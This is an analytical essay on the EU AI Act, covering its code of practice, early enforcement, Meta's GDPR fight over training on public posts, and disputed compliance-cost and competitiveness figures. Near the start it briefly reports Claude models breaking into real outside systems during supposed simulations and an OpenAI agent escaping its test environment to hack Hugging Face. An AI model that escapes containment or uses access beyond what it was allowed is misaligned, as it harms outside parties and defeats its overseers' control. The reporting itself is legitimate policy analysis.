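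Calling the risk "theoretical" was more defensible in February 2025 than it is now. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Some of the risk is therefore practical, although the incidents don't show that the Act's duties are the right remedy.

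### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. Carlo Casonato, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Trento, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in his introduction to a 2025 forum in the *BioLaw Journal*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

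Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The long list of signatories suggests that large developers can accept the duties, but it is weak evidence about whether smaller ones can.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and that supervision had been very cooperative until then. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

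The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the office was still gathering information in late November and wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

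Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. That wording probably helps the Commission if the model was already on sale in the EU when the test went wrong, but it helps much less if the model was unreleased.

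The AI Office's safety unit also has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Năsulea and Wang feared heavy-handed rules for imaginary dangers, but the more obvious problem in 2026 has been that the rules may not cover a real danger and that there are few people to enforce them.

### Training on public posts

In their preface, Sileoni and Stagnaro separately criticise European limits on the data used to train models. Many models train on public material that adults have shared on social networks. This is uncontroversial elsewhere, they write, but Europe often prevents it. They attribute these restrictions to the near-absolute view of privacy that Scorza disputes, and think they block experiments and may also keep new services out of Europe. They name Britain and France as countries looking for a solution,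 and say that the French privacy authority has begun to consider how its decisions affect incentives to innovate.

Sileoni and Stagnaro describe an obstacle to training AI models on people's posts that comes mainly from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The AI Act doesn't require people's consent for such training, and it leaves the GDPR in force. Because Sileoni and Stagnaro mention both laws in the same passage, a reader could easily blame the AI Act for the obstacle.

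The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The last condition requires the authorities to balance the two sides, which fits Scorza's reply. They can still do so slowly or badly, and Meta's case is a good test of whether they did.

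In May 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta should ask for consent and had made it hard to object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked it to wait, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan.

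In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities, for an opinion on the law. The board answered on 17 December that legitimate interest can justify training AI on personal data, depending on factors such as whether people could reasonably expect this use and what the company does to limit the harm.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training. On 21 May the Irish regulator said Meta had improved its plan in response to the regulator's concerns, with clearer notices, an easier objection form and more protection for the data, and asked for a report on how these measures worked. Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction. In the court's preliminary view, Meta had a legitimate interest and could not pursue it as effectively by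 milder means. The court gave weight to the posts already being public and to users being able to object or make them private. Training began on 27 May 2025.

Europe delayed Meta's plan by about eleven months but didn't stop it. The plan was still on hold when the preface appeared in November 2024, so the complaint was fair at the time. Britain's case weakens the argument that the text of the law was to blame, because Britain had kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU. Meta paused there too, but after talks with the British regulator it announced in September 2024 that it would resume. The regulator said that it hadn't approved the plan and that Meta was responsible for complying. A different style of enforcement under nearly the same rules therefore shortened the delay by most of a year, which supports the part of Sileoni and Stagnaro's complaint that concerns regulators.

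Their French example is less certain, because in the book's introduction Flavio Arzarello of Meta says only that a discussion has begun in France about making innovation one of the things the authority must protect.

Arzarello also argues, plausibly, that models trained without European data will neglect European culture. His claim that models don't memorise the content they train on is less convincing. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. A person whose details end up in a model can't easily have them removed, so there is some sense in settling the legal question before training starts.

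Meta, which supported the book, had an obvious interest in this argument. The preface describes the blocked activity as training on public posts by adults, which matches the plan that Meta then had on hold. Facebook and Instagram give Meta a vast supply of such posts, so an easier rule would help it more than a European start-up with no social network. An eleven-month delay is a real drawback regardless of Meta's interest, but Meta's case shows more about how caution affects Meta than about how it affects European developers.

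Repealing the AI Act would not have changed any of this, because Meta paused before the Act entered into force and resumed two months before the duties on general-purpose models applied. Getting faster answers on training data would require changing the GDPR or the way authorities enforce it. As a step in that direction, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI.

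## Compliance costs, innovation and Europe's competitiveness

Diana Năsulea and Wang warn that the AI Act could burden small firms disproportionately. In the report that Stagnaro and Năsulea edited, they write that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or about 4 percent of its revenue, to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. The figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American technology think tank ITIF. The Center published it in July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act and three years before the final version became law.

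### The €400,000 estimate

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the Center's analyst Benjamin Mueller adds that the cost would take about 40 percent of such a firm's profits, assuming it earns €1 million a year. His numbers are based on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CEPS (the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank) and two consultancies wrote for the Commission.

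For that study Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, estimated what a company with 100 employees would spend to put one medical device on the market. A lot depends on whether the company already has a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. His items for the first year add up as follows:

| Cost in the first year | No quality system yet | Existing quality system |
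|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audits and reviews | €77,100–114,150 | €77,100–114,150 |
| Training and documents | €14,800–34,800 | €14,270–34,270 |
| An employee to keep it all up to date | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| Total | €264,400–401,450 | €189,150–246,200 |

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), written by the researchers behind the study, argues that €400,000 is too high. It suggests that Mueller simply added the €330,000 setup cost to the €71,400 for a year's upkeep. This objection is weak, because the researchers' own study adds the same two sums and gives the total. Their stronger point is that the total is the top of the range for a company that starts with no quality system, and that most of it is a one-off cost. From the second year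 the company would pay about €71,400 a year, or 0.7 percent of a €10 million turnover. Năsulea and Wang cite the CEPS correction, but only for its point that high-risk systems are a small part of the AI market.

The estimate also fits medical devices better than most of the systems the Act covers. Under Article 43, a company that sells recruitment software assesses its own product, so it doesn't need outside audits, and without them the top figure falls to about €287,000. An employer that only buys the software doesn't need a quality management system, although Mueller writes of firms that "deploy" high-risk AI.

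Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study values an hour of staff time at €32, but most of the experts at its workshop said that AI specialists cost more. It also leaves out the income a company loses while it waits for certification. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave a far smaller figure, €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complies. The Commission's figures exclude the cost of setting up a quality system, which explains most of the difference. A company's own costs therefore depend largely on how much of such a system it already has.

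Mueller's estimate for the whole economy, €31 billion over five years, is much worse. According to CEPS, he seems to have applied a 17 percent compliance cost to all investment in AI. The study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, and the 17 percent applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Its totals for Europe from 2021 to 2025, including conformity checks, come to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of Mueller's figure. CEPS accepts that other researchers could reasonably dispute the 10 percent assumption. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) points out that the €31 billion leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad. That is fair, but it doesn't justify applying the compliance cost to the whole AI market when the duties cover only a small part of it.

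### Small firms and fixed costs

The argument about small firms still holds after these corrections. A cost of €400,000 is 4 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 million, but 0.04 percent for one with €1 billion. This comparison slightly understates the large company's costs, because a large company has more staff to train and more sites to audit. But a large company can also spread the cost of a quality system over many products.

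The CEPS study allows a more careful calculation, because it treats about half of most set-up costs as fixed and assumes that the rest rise with the number of employees. For a company with no quality system, the high estimate in euros is

$$C(n) = 235{,}625 + 165{,}825 \times \frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of employees, up to 100. A company with 100 employees pays about €4,000 per employee. A company with ten pays about €252,000 in total, or €25,000 per employee. The study's authors accept that the initial cost may deter newcomers from high-risk AI, and some of the people they interviewed said they might avoid regulated systems altogether.

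The final Act includes some concessions that the 2021 estimate doesn't reflect. Small firms may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, and every provider may adapt its quality system to its size. Companies with fewer than ten employees can meet parts of the quality requirement in a simplified way. When an outside body has to assess a small firm's system, it must take the firm's size into account when setting its fee. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would open the simplified quality system to all small and medium-sized firms. These concessions reduce the fixed costs but don't remove them, and nobody has yet measured the reduction.

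### What companies say

More recent evidence comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, all held in September and October 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it. The researchers chose companies and civil society groups from a range of sectors and sizes. That is a sensible way to identify the kinds of problems that exist, but it can't show how common they are, and the study doesn't measure costs in euros.

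Most interviewees supported the Act's aims. The software company SAP said it preferred one European law to 27 national ones, which is also Stagnaro's argument against Musk. Most complaints were about duplication. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with existing German banking rules. If that is right, the Act requires little new work from N26, but the bank may have to document the same work twice for different authorities.

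Small companies described a heavier burden. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology firm Zana, said a start-up with a high-risk product has to hire a regulatory officer on its first day, alongside its chief technologist. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes recruitment software, called compliance virtually impossible for smaller companies and described the Act as about a thousand pages long, though the official text is 144 pages. She also said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" for Empion, which had prepared early and regarded documentation as part of good engineering. Her two statements are compatible if preparation makes the difference, but they are a reason not to take "impossible" literally.

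Some companies were already limiting or avoiding high-risk AI nearly a year before the duties were due to apply, which is the most useful finding for IBL's case. Customers were hesitating too. Carsten Kraus, an AI entrepreneur, described clients who might want a camera to stop a machine when a worker's face shows that something is wrong, but did not know whether the EU allows it. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work but makes an exception for safety, so the camera is probably legal. A factory that rejects the camera for fear of the law loses a safety device without protecting anyone's rights.

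Hacker and colleagues also heard that customers are turning to big suppliers such as Microsoft because they assume these suppliers comply with the Act. If this is widespread, a law that many people associate with restraining American technology companies will help those companies against European competitors. Better guidance would reduce this effect, since much of it comes from uncertainty about what the rules require.

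### Is Europe falling further behind?

Năsulea and Wang claim that Europe's AI funding is growing more slowly than that of its rivals, and say this underscores the problems that strict rules cause. Their figures are projections from the data company Statista, in billions of euros:

| | 2025 | 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 41.83 | 141.80 | 3.39-fold |
| United States | 66.21 | 223.70 | 3.38-fold |
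| China | 45.45 | 154.80 | 3.41-fold |

All three grow at practically the same rate. The gap between the EU and the United States widens from €24 billion to €82 billion because both numbers more than triple, but the EU stays at about 63 percent of the American level throughout. These projections therefore provide no evidence that regulation is slowing Europe down.

The figures probably don't measure investment either. Năsulea and Wang call them investment in the text, but their chart is titled "AI Market Size", which normally means what customers in a region spend. A German company that pays for an American chatbot enlarges the EU market without investing in European AI.

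Actual investment data look much worse for Europe. In the introduction to Sileoni and Stagnaro's book, Flavio Arzarello of Meta quotes the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The EU raises 5 percent of the world's venture capital, against 52 percent for the United States and 40 percent for China. Since 2013 American investors have set up 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, while EU investors have set up 11. Năsulea and Wang could have used these numbers to strengthen their case that Europe is behind, but the gap opened well before the AI Act, so the numbers can't show that the Act caused it.

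### Does regulation explain the lag?

Sileoni and Stagnaro start their preface with two pie charts. The first, which Commissioner Thierry Breton kept at the top of his X profile for months, showed Europe as the only continent with rules on AI. Matteo Zullo, a researcher and YouTuber, replied with the colours reversed, to show that AI was developing everywhere except Europe. Sileoni and Stagnaro ask whether Europe's rules help explain why AI is developing elsewhere.

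The joke is good, but the charts are weak evidence. Breton's chart is true only if one ignores China, which had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI by August 2023. Some Chinese services must pass a security assessment before the public can use them, which is ex ante regulation, yet China is still Europe's main rival after the United States. State support and a huge home market may explain why Chinese companies succeed despite these rules, but that would mean such factors matter more than regulation.

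Sileoni and Stagnaro end their preface with a similar objection from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University who supports the EU's digital laws. She thinks the attention to digital regulation distracts from more important causes of Europe's gap with the United States. National borders still divide the European market, and European companies have less access to investors willing to take risks. American bankruptcy law punishes failure less, and American universities produce and attract more of the necessary talent.

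The opening chapter of *Digital Revival?* largely supports her. In it, the French economist Cécile Philippe blames a shortage of long-term savings, although the report is subtitled "How regulation prevents the rise of European tech leaders". At the end of 2021, pension funds held assets worth 34 percent of GDP in the EU, compared with an average of 100 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Philippe also criticises regulation, but mainly the financial rules that keep banks and insurers from funding risky companies.

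Sileoni and Stagnaro find Bradford's account convincing in many respects. They add an example from the legal scholars Casimiro Nigro and Luca Enriques, who say that the contract terms American venture capitalists use most are illegal or of doubtful validity in Italy. But Sileoni and Stagnaro say Bradford's objection strengthens their doubts about over-regulation, because if Europe's lag comes from structural problems, Europe should deal with those first and be cautious about regulating digital markets.

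This works as an argument about priorities, because legislators have limited time and one can reasonably think that the EU should have spent more of it on capital markets. But anyone who uses it to answer the question about the two charts concedes most of the point, by accepting that the main causes lie elsewhere. The argument also doesn't affect the case for the AI Act itself, since a shortage of venture capital has no bearing on whether recruitment software discriminates.

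A better reply, which Sileoni and Stagnaro don't quite make, is that the same rule could do more damage in Europe because of the weaknesses Bradford lists. A start-up that struggles to raise money is less able to pay €250,000 before its first sale than one in California with rich investors. If so, regulation is a contributing cause, and this is a specific reason to lower fixed costs for new companies.

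### Income per head

In his introduction, Arzarello writes that income per head in the EU and the United States was essentially equal in the early 2000s, but that by 2023 it was $80,000 in the United States and $40,000 in the EU. He lists the European approach to regulation among the causes.

Arzarello's starting point is wrong. In current dollars, the measure behind his 2023 figures, income per head in 2000 was about $36,000 in the United States and about $17,000 in today's EU members, so the United States was already twice as rich. Exchange rates distort such comparisons, and a strong euro made the gap look much smaller around 2008. Draghi's report, which Arzarello quotes elsewhere, adjusts for differences in prices and finds that EU income per head was 31 percent below the American level in 2002 and 34 percent below in 2023. The gap is serious and persistent, but most of it is older than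 every law that Arzarello criticises.

He also says the main cause is an incomplete single market, where companies face 27 sets of national rules that an American competitor doesn't face at home. Bradford holds a similar view.

### Effects before the rules apply

Most of the high-risk duties won't apply before December 2027, so for now they can affect innovation only through what companies expect. Such effects can be real, because an investor deciding in 2026 whether to fund a medical start-up has to consider the rules of 2028. The interviews therefore matter despite their small number.

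Products that companies withhold from Europe are easier to observe. Arzarello says Meta wouldn't release a model in Europe that handles images and speech as well as text, and he blames uneven application of rules such as the GDPR. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released them the following spring. European customers did have to wait, even if a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it for a delay.

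Economists have measured a larger effect for the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. All this is decent evidence for Sileoni and Stagnaro's general claim that European digital rules can keep new products away, but only indirect evidence about the AI Act, because it mainly concerns other laws.

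### Proposals for change

The Act already contains a version of most of the changes that the EPICENTER report recommends:

- Clearer terms. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and other systems by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed the deadline, so this criticism is still fair.
- Regular updating. Articles 7 and 112, on the high-risk list and the yearly reviews, already provide for this.
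- Regulatory sandboxes. Năsulea and Wang recommend "establishing" them for small firms, but the Act as adopted in 2024 already required every member state to have at least one by August 2026, generally free of charge for small firms. The Digital Omnibus proposal would add one at EU level.
- Help for small firms. The Act requires member states to offer training and advice, but it doesn't provide a budget to help small firms comply. Hoxha asked for public funding too, so that a start-up could test its product before building a regulatory department.

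Hacker and colleagues want bigger changes than this, although they support the Act and reject deregulation. They would rely more on existing product laws to oversee AI in products such as medical devices, which would remove much of the duplication.

Draghi went further in a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025. He said that the first rules, including the bans, had arrived without major complications, but he wanted the EU to pause the high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks better. The Digital Omnibus partly did this by delaying the rules for systems such as recruitment software by 16 months, but it set a fixed date instead of waiting for evidence. An open-ended pause would make the drawbacks hard to learn, because nobody would have to follow the rules. Sandboxes could provide some of the evidence, though mostly from companies that volunteer.

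Civil society groups in the Bertelsmann study opposed a general delay. Jürgen Bering of the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte expected authorities to be short of staff and lenient at first anyway, and said a formal pause would also protect companies that break the rules deliberately. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, suggested the narrower alternative of two years without strict enforcement for small and medium-sized firms. This would help the companies with the highest fixed costs relative to their size, while large vendors would still have to comply.
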